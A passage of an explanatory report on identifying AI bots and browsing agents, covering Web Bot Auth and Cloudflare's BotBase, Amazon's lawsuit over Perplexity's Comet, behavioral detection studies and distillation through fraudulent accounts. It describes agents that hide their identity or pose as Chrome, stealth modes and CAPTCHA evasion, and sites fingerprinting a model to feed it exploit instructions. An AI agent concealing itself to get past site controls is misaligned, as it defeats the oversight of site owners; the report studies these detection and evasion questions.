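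Signatures could have helped with the dispute over BrowserBase. A request can carry more than one signature, so a company that rents out browsers and its customer could both sign it. If BrowserBase and Perplexity had both done this, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests separately from those of BrowserBase's other customers, but this would still have depended on Perplexity choosing to sign.

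Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. On September 1, 2026, Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, published the first draft adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Some companies have started signing requests before the standard is finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already doing so in August 2025, as Corral and colleagues reported.

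Few figures exist on the adoption of Web Bot Auth. In August 2026, Laxman wrote in *BotBase for Operators* that Cloudflare's directory contained hundreds of bots that declare what they do, and that the number of new bots submitted each year had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Operators can join the directory without signing their bots' requests, so neither number measures use of Web Bot Auth.

### A directory that also judges conduct

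A signature does not show whether a bot behaves well. Cloudflare tries to address that question with BotBase, a directory it launched on July 1, 2026. Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes BotBase as a searchable list of all known bots and agents, with categories such as search, training and agent.

Cloudflare's documentation lists two requirements for a bot to be labeled "Verified". The bot must identify itself honestly in a way Cloudflare can check, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable user agent, or a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address. It must also obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have seen it attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences. The label therefore covers a bot's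 conduct as well as its identity. As written, the requirements exclude an assistant that ignores robots.txt because a user asked for the page, which is the practice Perplexity defended.

Lee and Elmore write in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare will "unverify" a bot that abuses the trust it has earned, so a bot that misbehaves under its own name can lose its verified status. BotBase can also record it as a bad bot, whereas Cloudflare's previous directory listed only good ones.

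The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically, but a bot's category now determines its access. A news site can admit verified search crawlers and refuse verified training crawlers, a distinction it could already make in robots.txt.

Cloudflare has automated most of the admission process. Laxman explains that its software looks for duplicates, checks that the user agent is specific enough to identify one bot, and tests the proof of identity, for example by validating the signature. Employees review the unclear cases. All the checks he lists concern the bot's entry and its identity. Conduct is harder to check before admission because Cloudflare has to see what the bot does on real sites.

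Cloudflare also has to know who runs the bot it is watching. An operator could run a well-behaved signed crawler and send a second, unsigned one to sites that refuse the first. To withdraw the label, Cloudflare would have to attribute the unsigned traffic to that operator, which is the same kind of inference Perplexity disputed in 2025.

### The gatekeeper objection

Perplexity warned in its reply of a "two-tiered internet", in which people's access depends on whether "infrastructure controllers" have approved their tools. The warning was self-serving, but BotBase strengthens it. Cloudflare defines good conduct, gathers the evidence, decides who has violated the definition and sells the product that acts on the decision. It can also make money when AI companies pay to crawl through the marketplace. A startup that loses its verified status could find it harder to reach many websites at once.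 Laxman says operators can now see why Cloudflare rejected a submission and try again, but he doesn't describe a way to contest an accusation of evasion.

Cloudflare replies that each site owner makes the final decision and that nobody has to use its list. Web Bot Auth works without Cloudflare, since any server can download a bot's public key and check the signature itself. Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for lists of signing bots. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, the format lets a site take keys from several registries at once. A nonprofit or a group of publishers could therefore run a competing registry.

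This reply is convincing about keys but less so about reputations. Anyone can check a signature, but very few organizations see enough of the web to know that a bot behaves well on one site and badly on another, and Meunier and Major deliberately leave out any way for site owners to share their opinions of a bot. Owners also tend to keep the settings they are given, as Liu and colleagues found in their study of artists' websites, so in practice the large intermediary's default may matter more than the owner's right to change it.

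Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a different design that would let sites tell wanted from unwanted automated traffic and limit its rate without linking a request to a specific sender. That would suit a site that only needs to prevent server overload, but a publisher that wants to admit one AI company and refuse another would still need to know which company operates each bot.

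### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

By 2026 Cloudflare was describing AI agents in terms that Perplexity might have used. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* calls the modern user agent "truly a user's agent". A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity centers on whether such an agent has to identify itself. The case concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account.

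Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity then declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer complained in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon also demanded in the letter that Comet stop posing as Chrome, Search Engine Journal reports. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

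A store could, in principle, require agents to identify themselves and still let them in. But Amazon had already refused Perplexity's agents, so if they had identified themselves, Perplexity's customers would have lost a tool they had chosen to use on their own Amazon accounts. Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide which outside services may place orders with it, as restaurants do with delivery apps, and that it can't do so for agents it can't identify.

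On March 9, 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access and that its customers' permission didn't change that, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. It threw the order out on August 4.

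The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

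The ruling did not decide whether an agent must declare itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not protect a company that fetches pages from its own servers or from rented cloud browsers, as in the dispute with Cloudflare, because in those cases the user's computer doesn't contact the website.

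Under the court's approach, Amazon might sue the user if the user is the one accessing Amazon, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy's post. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every website set its own contractual limits on access. But he also sees the case for enforcing a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly, and he doubts there is an easy answer.

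MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost again on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violated the conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognized it by something other than its declared name.

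## Telling AI browsing agents from people by how they act

An AI browsing agent is a program that gives a language model control of a web browser. To complete a task such as booking a flight or filling a shopping cart, the model repeatedly receives a screenshot or the code of a page and chooses what to click or type next. Perplexity's Comet, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, contains such an agent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer others. Agents often don't identify themselves, so a website that wants to treat them differently from people has to recognize them some other way.

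### Why names and one-time tests fail

Most agents use Chrome or a browser built on the same code, so they can send the same user agent string as millions of people. Many also run on the user's own computer and share its IP address. Blocking that string or address would block the user along with the agent. Agents could sign their requests, but *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four of the seven agents studied as not doing so.

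Puzzles meant to stop bots are also becoming less effective. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test websites with various defenses and asked six agents to fill in a short form on each. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, got past every defense, including two CAPTCHA services. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome also got past them all with one of the two models tested.

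### What a website can observe

The earliest evidence comes before any page loads, when the browser connects and sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods it supports. The list depends on the software, so a simple download script usually sends a different list than Chrome does. But an agent that controls Chrome on the user's computer sends Chrome's list from the user's network address.

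Each request carries headers, and some agents get these wrong. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had combinations of headers that no real browser would send. For example, a real browser would not mark a request for an image inside a page as though no page had asked for it. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents never sent the header that gives the user's preferred language.

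Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read properties of the browser and computer, such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. In tests by Wang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, reported 13 cores, an unusual number for a home computer. But these properties identify a computer better than they identify who is using it. When Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on the same Mac, all three had the same browser fingerprint.

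The script can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one depends directly on who or what is operating the browser.

Two of the studies measured how accurately each kind of evidence identifies visitors. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits from agents, older automation tools and their own manual browsing on two Linux computers. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages of forms, buttons and panels. They compared the agents with 30 people and with 30 sessions from each of three conventional crawlers. Both teams trained classifiers to identify each visitor as a specific program or a person. The table gives the share of visits the classifiers identified correctly.

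| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | not tested alone |
| Connection setup | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Request headers | counted with browser properties | 82.0% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | not tested |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 85.7% |
| Behavior on the page | not tested | 100% |
| Everything combined | 99.3% | 100% |

Mistaking one agent for another counts as an error here, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the classifier confused agents with people. Kang and colleagues' figures for connection setup and headers also include the three crawlers, which the classifier recognized every time. Without the crawlers, the figures drop to about 67% for connection setup and 74% for headers.

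The perfect scores may partly reflect the experimental setup. All 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so a classifier could partly have learned to recognize the laptop. The behavioral features also included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs, a clue that agents may not leave on a real website.

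### The FP-Agent experiment

Of these studies, the one Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 had the largest human sample and the most detailed look at behavior. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for a product and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each. Five were commercial products (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Meta's Manus) and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

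Mouse movement most clearly separated the agents from people. A person's pointer travels across the page in a curve, changing speed and direction. The agents produced no movement between clicks, so the pointer appeared at the next button at the moment of the click.

Typing differed almost as much. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when it reported running on a Mac. Claude for Chrome normally filled fields without keystrokes. When the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys one at a time, but with average gaps of only 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students typed much more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

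Scrolling was a weaker clue. Agents moved down the page in jumps, some of them straight to the element they needed, while most people scrolled for longer and less evenly. ChatGPT Agent was an exception, as its scrolls were longer on average than the students'.

Wang and colleagues described each session with 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features. They trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of sessions assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall (R), the share of sessions in a class that are assigned to it. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so a perfect classifier scores 1. Averaged over eight classes (the seven agents and the human group), FP-Agent scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behavioral features alone and 1.0000 with both.

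The test set had roughly 1,500 sessions, so a score of 0.9994 corresponds to about one mistake. The combined classifier made none, but only about 109 of those sessions were human. With zero errors in 109 sessions, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. That bound assumes the sessions are independent, but each student contributed several. If the researchers split the sessions at random, most students would have appeared in both the training and the test data.

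Speed is another limitation. Behavioral features needed about three minutes of activity to reach their best score, and the agents typically finished a task within three minutes. Adding browser features cut the wait to about one minute. To stop an agent before it submits a form, a website will often have to act on a less reliable score.

### Was the comparison with Cloudflare fair?

Wang and colleagues also switched on two free Cloudflare controls, AI Crawl Control and Block AI Bots, and ran the agents again. All seven agents except Manus completed their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it had identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished. Wang and colleagues conclude that FP-Agent detected all seven agents and Cloudflare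 only one.

This comparison is unfair to Cloudflare as a test of which detector is better. FP-Agent had been trained on about 800 sessions from each of these agents, on the same website and the same tasks. Cloudflare's free controls had no such training and are mainly meant to block known AI crawlers. Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid bot detection, and its behavioral system, Precursor, did not yet exist as a product. They also compared what FP-Agent recognized with what Cloudflare blocked, but Cloudflare might recognize an agent and still let it in, particularly if the agent signs its requests.

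The result does support the narrower claim that a small website using Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots would have stopped only one of these seven agents. Fayolle and colleagues also found that Cloudflare's free tools let through even cURL, a download program that announces its own name. They suspect that Cloudflare trusted the requests because they came from a university's network.

### When the agent changes

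A fingerprint is useful only while the agent keeps behaving the same way. Wang and colleagues examined a mild change in behavior by training FP-Agent on two tasks and testing it on the third. The behavioral score fell from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but they would help less on a real website, where an agent may share a computer with its user.

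*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could identify which language model controlled a visitor, assuming the site had already identified the visitor as an agent. The researchers ran 14 models on Wikipedia question-answering tasks and Amazon shopping tasks, using the same harness (the software that connects a model to a browser) for all of them. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing.

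The study's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for the most recognizable model on one set of tasks. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, against roughly 7% for random guessing. That is still impressive, since the models shared a browser and a harness. The data included no human visitors, so the study doesn't show how often this method would mistake a person for an agent.

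Timing was the most informative signal, and adding random pauses between actions sharply reduced the performance of a classifier that had not been trained on them. Retraining it on sessions with pauses restored most of its performance. Giving the models a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. A website can therefore adapt to these changes if it obtains labeled examples of the new behavior. Retraining took about three seconds, but collecting the original examples took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercially hosted models.

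Changing the harness reduced performance more. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Transfer between websites was also poor, at 30% from Wikipedia to Amazon and 26% in the other direction. A model's fingerprint therefore seems specific to the harness and the website, so a detector trained for one site may need new training for another.

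The classifier also has difficulty recognizing when a model is new. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. It usually did only slightly better than chance. On three of the four sets of tasks, it did worse than chance at flagging ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, the model behind the 96% figure, because it misidentified Seed-2.0-Lite as one of the models it was trained on.

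Some agents have a "stealth" mode meant to make them harder to detect. Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made agents easier to detect, because they changed only some of the details a website can check, and the resulting contradictions gave the agents away. Browser Use's stealth mode also connected from addresses with a bad reputation. An address-checking service flagged 98% of its visits as abusive, compared with 2% for the ordinary cloud version. Both Browser Use and a crawling agent called Crawl4AI passed Google's invisible CAPTCHA in ordinary mode and failed it in stealth mode. But Crawl4AI's stealth modes got past a Cloudflare defense that had stopped the ordinary version.

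Kang and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, but they did remove the features most likely to identify a particular computer or network. This lowered the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.71 for connection setup and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, while the behavioral score stayed perfect. They argue that an agent would find it hard to imitate a person on every layer at once. This is plausible, but present-day stealth modes are weak evidence for it, because they disguise agents poorly and a more careful disguise might succeed.

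Ordinary product updates may also weaken fingerprints. Wang and colleagues found that no agent they observed moved the pointer between clicks. Kang and colleagues later recorded pointer paths of more than 150 pixels on one page for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. The studies used different Claude products, and a path could consist of a few long jumps, but a website that identifies agents by a motionless pointer might already be missing some.

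### A cheap test and a continuous one

Some bots are much easier to catch. In *Shy Guys* (March 2026), Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues look at whether a visitor requests the favicon, the small icon that a browser shows on a page's tab. Browsers fetch it automatically, but many scraping programs don't, because they never display the page. The researchers also check the user agent, for example to see whether it names a browser version that has been obsolete for two years. Ordinary web server logs already contain all of this information, so the site needs no script and the visitor notices nothing.

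Van Boxem and colleagues analyzed 4.6 million requests. To measure errors, they took human traffic from a university's online learning site and bot traffic from a decoy site that no person had reason to visit. Their method detected 67.6% of the bot requests and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the human ones. Lists of known bots caught between 8% and 18% of the bot requests but flagged almost no people.

The evidence for the favicon itself is limited, despite the number of requests. Over 11 days, the daily number of addresses that fetched the icon rose and fell with the number that submitted coursework, but this doesn't show that the test classified each visitor correctly. On the decoy site, only 8% of addresses fetched the icon, which is more direct evidence that most simple bots skip it.

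An agent that drives an up-to-date copy of Chrome should pass these tests, because Chrome fetches the icon for it. Cloudflare's Precursor is meant to detect such visitors. Cloudflare began offering it to all customers on July 13, 2026, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Precursor adds a script to the website's pages that records behavior throughout the visit. This behavior includes mouse movement, scrolling, typing rhythm, clipboard activity and how long the page stays visible, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

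Precursor looks for contradictions in these records, such as typing when no text field is selected. It also compares movement with what a human hand can do. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that a wrist tends to move a mouse in an arc, with a slight tremor, while a simple bot moves it in straight lines or perfect curves. The score builds up over the session, so a bot can't erase its record by reloading the page.

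Detecting agents by their behavior requires much closer surveillance of everyone who visits a site. Elmore and Wolters write that Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys a person presses, and that Cloudflare doesn't link the data to accounts or lasting profiles. These limits are worthwhile, but rhythm and habits can also help identify a person. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on more than 150,000 people, who lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. Visitors to a site that uses Precursor have to trust Cloudflare's account of how it handles the data.

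Website owners can install Precursor with little effort, and Cloudflare said at launch that it would be free until its general release later in the year. The favicon test needs someone who can read server logs, but it costs almost nothing to run and doesn't depend on an outside company.

The cheaper method has better public evidence. Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites) in 24 hours, or about 2,800 per zone. This shows that Precursor can run on a very large scale, but not how often its evaluations were right. Lee and Elmore give neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. They also say the data confirmed that suspicious behavior often begins partway through a visit. Without independent evidence of who was in control, that pattern could partly reflect how Precursor assigns its scores.

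### People who look like agents

Several traits that separated agents from students are also common among people who use assistive technology. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, so they may never move a mouse and may jump straight between headings. Dictation software enters whole phrases at once. Someone who controls the pointer with their eyes or head won't produce the wrist arcs that Elmore and Wolters describe. Even a password manager fills in a field without any keystrokes, which Wang and colleagues found typical of Claude.

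None of the studies tested disabled people as a separate group. The human data came from undergraduates earning course credit, 30 people on a borrowed laptop, users of a university learning site, and a few computer scientists visiting their own websites. Even an accurate overall false positive rate could hide a much higher rate among disabled people.

Privacy tools cause similar problems. Some browsers report false or standardized properties to stop advertisers from tracking their users, and this may resemble an agent's stealth mode. When people block scripts, a behavioral detector has no data to examine. Van Boxem and colleagues' rule about obsolete browsers can flag people with old phones, and they recommend giving flagged visitors a further test instead of blocking them.

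A further test also burdens people, especially those who find CAPTCHAs difficult. Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation describes two modes for site owners. The default mode works in the background, while the stricter mode may interrupt visitors with a challenge and blocks requests that lack a cookie proving they passed. In either mode, Precursor can withdraw that proof and challenge someone again during the same visit. A person whose ordinary behavior looks automated could therefore face repeated tests after passing the first.

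A person and an agent can also share a session. Lee and Elmore give the example of someone who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated shopping assistant. They report that control often passes from person to agent and back. FP-Agent has no label for shared sessions, because every session in its training data was entirely human or entirely automated. If a score accumulates over the whole session, the person's earlier behavior could hide the agent, or the agent's behavior could count against the person who takes over again.

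Scoring each part of the visit separately would be more accurate in principle, but short stretches contain little evidence. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the average F1 score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50. An agent might need fewer than 50 events to complete a checkout.

### What follows from recognizing an agent

In Wang and colleagues' data, 93% of the sessions came from agents. On most websites, people will far outnumber browsing agents, so the base-rate problem applies. Suppose one session in 100 comes from an agent, and a detector catches every agent but has the 2.7% false positive rate that FP-Agent's test could not rule out. Nearly three-quarters of the sessions it flags would then be human. FP-Agent's true false positive rate may well be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it was below 0.1% would have required about 3,000 independent human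 sessions with no false positives.

The favicon test is a crude check for any bot, with a 3% false positive rate. But a site owner can act on its flags with more confidence than on those of a much more accurate test for browsing agents, because simple bots are so common. Van Boxem and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that bots make about half of all requests for web pages. If half of a site's requests came from bots like those in the decoy sample, about 96% of the favicon test's flags would be correct.

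Even when a website correctly flags a visitor as an AI agent, it learns little about whether the agent is doing harm. A fingerprint reflects the agent's software, and the same software can book a train ticket for its user or try stolen passwords on a hundred accounts. The pointer would jump to the login button the same way in both cases. To tell these uses apart, the website has to look at what the agent is doing, such as how many accounts it tries to enter. Some agents are assistive technology for people who find a website hard to operate themselves.

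A malicious website could also use fingerprints to identify which model is visiting and show it instructions designed to exploit that model's known weaknesses, while other visitors see a normal page. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning to users about this risk.

A store may still have legitimate reasons to refuse harmless agents, as Amazon does, or to count them separately from customers. The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how the store responds to it. Lee and Elmore describe several responses that Cloudflare plans to offer, including showing suspected bots fake prices or stock levels. If the detector has flagged a person, or an assistant shopping for one, a real customer sees false information. Cloudflare also plans a queue that slows down legitimate agents without turning them away, and a customer sent there by mistake would lose only some time.

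## Distillation campaigns run through thousands of fraudulent accounts

Websites that try to detect browsing agents assess one visitor at a time. This works poorly against a company that spreads its activity over thousands of accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer. Several American AI companies say competitors have used many accounts in this way to copy their models' abilities through a technique called distillation.

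### What distillation is

*Distillation* means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher"). Developers send prompts to the teacher, keep the useful answers and train the student to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

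AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model isn't in itself illegal, but it can break a contract. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. A provider can't tell from a single request whether the customer will read the answer or train on it.

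Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

### A ban based on location and ownership

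Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still become customers through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore excluded any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for distillation. RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, although some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

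The ownership rule ignores behavior, so it excludes the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company even if the subsidiary only wants help with bookkeeping. Anthropic also has to find out who owns each customer, which it can't tell from a company's name and address, and a customer that knows about the rule has a reason to hide its ownership.

Resellers make the rule much easier to evade because Anthropic sees only the reseller's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. These networks spread requests across Anthropic's API (which customers' software uses to reach the model) and outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests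 from unrelated customers.

Such resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some companies also share pools of premium subscriptions among their developers. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that send each request to whichever service has spare quota. Blocking one route therefore only moves the traffic to another.

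Fraudsters most often obtained accounts through Anthropic's programs for education, security research and startups. Anthropic has since tightened verification for those programs. Government ID checks on every user would make each account more expensive to obtain, but a reseller could still pay people with genuine documents to open accounts.

### Why a single account can look ordinary

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

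| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The 24,000 accounts generated 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. If an account stayed active for a month, that would be about 22 exchanges a day. A programmer working with a coding agent can exceed that in an hour, because the agent calls the model at every step. A reviewer looking at just one of the 24,000 accounts would see a moderately busy customer asking for help with code or data. A usage limit low enough to stop that account would also stop many real developers.

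The average number of exchanges per account varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged over 3,400 exchanges each, and those in the other two campaigns averaged about 570 or fewer. Some of Moonshot's accounts may therefore have been busy enough to attract attention individually. But the company used several types of account, which Anthropic says made it harder to see that they belonged together.

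### What connected the accounts

In Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of legitimate customers might write something similar. The campaign was recognizable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts send 30,000 such prompts, they send an average of only 100 each, and the repetition becomes obvious only when somebody compares the accounts.

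DeepSeek's accounts also synchronized their requests and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was dividing a job among them to get more answers and avoid detection. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An ordinary customer would have little reason to ask for this thousands of times, but it is very useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of accounts switching together point to one operator, although many individual customers also switch that quickly.

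Anthropic used identity data as well as behavior to find the campaigns, because a shared payment method is identity data. Payment details can be useful even under a false name, because the defender only has to notice that two supposedly unrelated accounts share them.

Legitimate use can also produce these signs. If a university pays for 300 accounts and students in a programming class do the same exercise at the same time, the provider would see similar prompts, a narrow topic, close timing and a shared payment method. But the class would stop after an hour and would be unlikely to ask for Claude's reasoning tens of thousands of times.

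### How Anthropic named the companies

Anthropic inferred from the pattern of requests that somebody was probably distilling Claude. To identify who, it relied mainly on identity data: network addresses, technical traces of the servers involved, and request metadata (information that accompanies a request apart from the prompt). In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Behavior helped Anthropic attribute one campaign to MiniMax, because the campaign's timing fitted the company's published product plans.

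This kind of attribution depends on traces the distillers leave, and SecureWorld reports that some now automatically strip identifying metadata from their requests. Metadata can also be false, since a researcher's name in a request is only a declared identity. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the names, and Anthropic says it has high confidence in its conclusions, but outsiders can't examine the records.

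As with BrowserBase in Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity, a fingerprint of a reseller's network doesn't show which customer sent a request. Anthropic can still ban the reseller's accounts. It needs the customer's name only if it wants to accuse a company publicly or a government wants to punish one.

### American accusations and the Chinese reply

OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, close to the size of DeepSeek's campaign against Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo in April accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models.

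In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation and attributed over 151 million requests between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Some of the increase could come from better detection.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the advisory gives no direct evidence that the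 government was aware.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and months after R1's release. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so Moonshot didn't need fraudulent accounts to use it.

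China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. Chen and Li complained in the state newspaper Global Times that the advisory contained no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). They quoted the commerce ministry, which described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

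Chinese officials had made much the same argument privately at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters in a story carried by AsiaOne.

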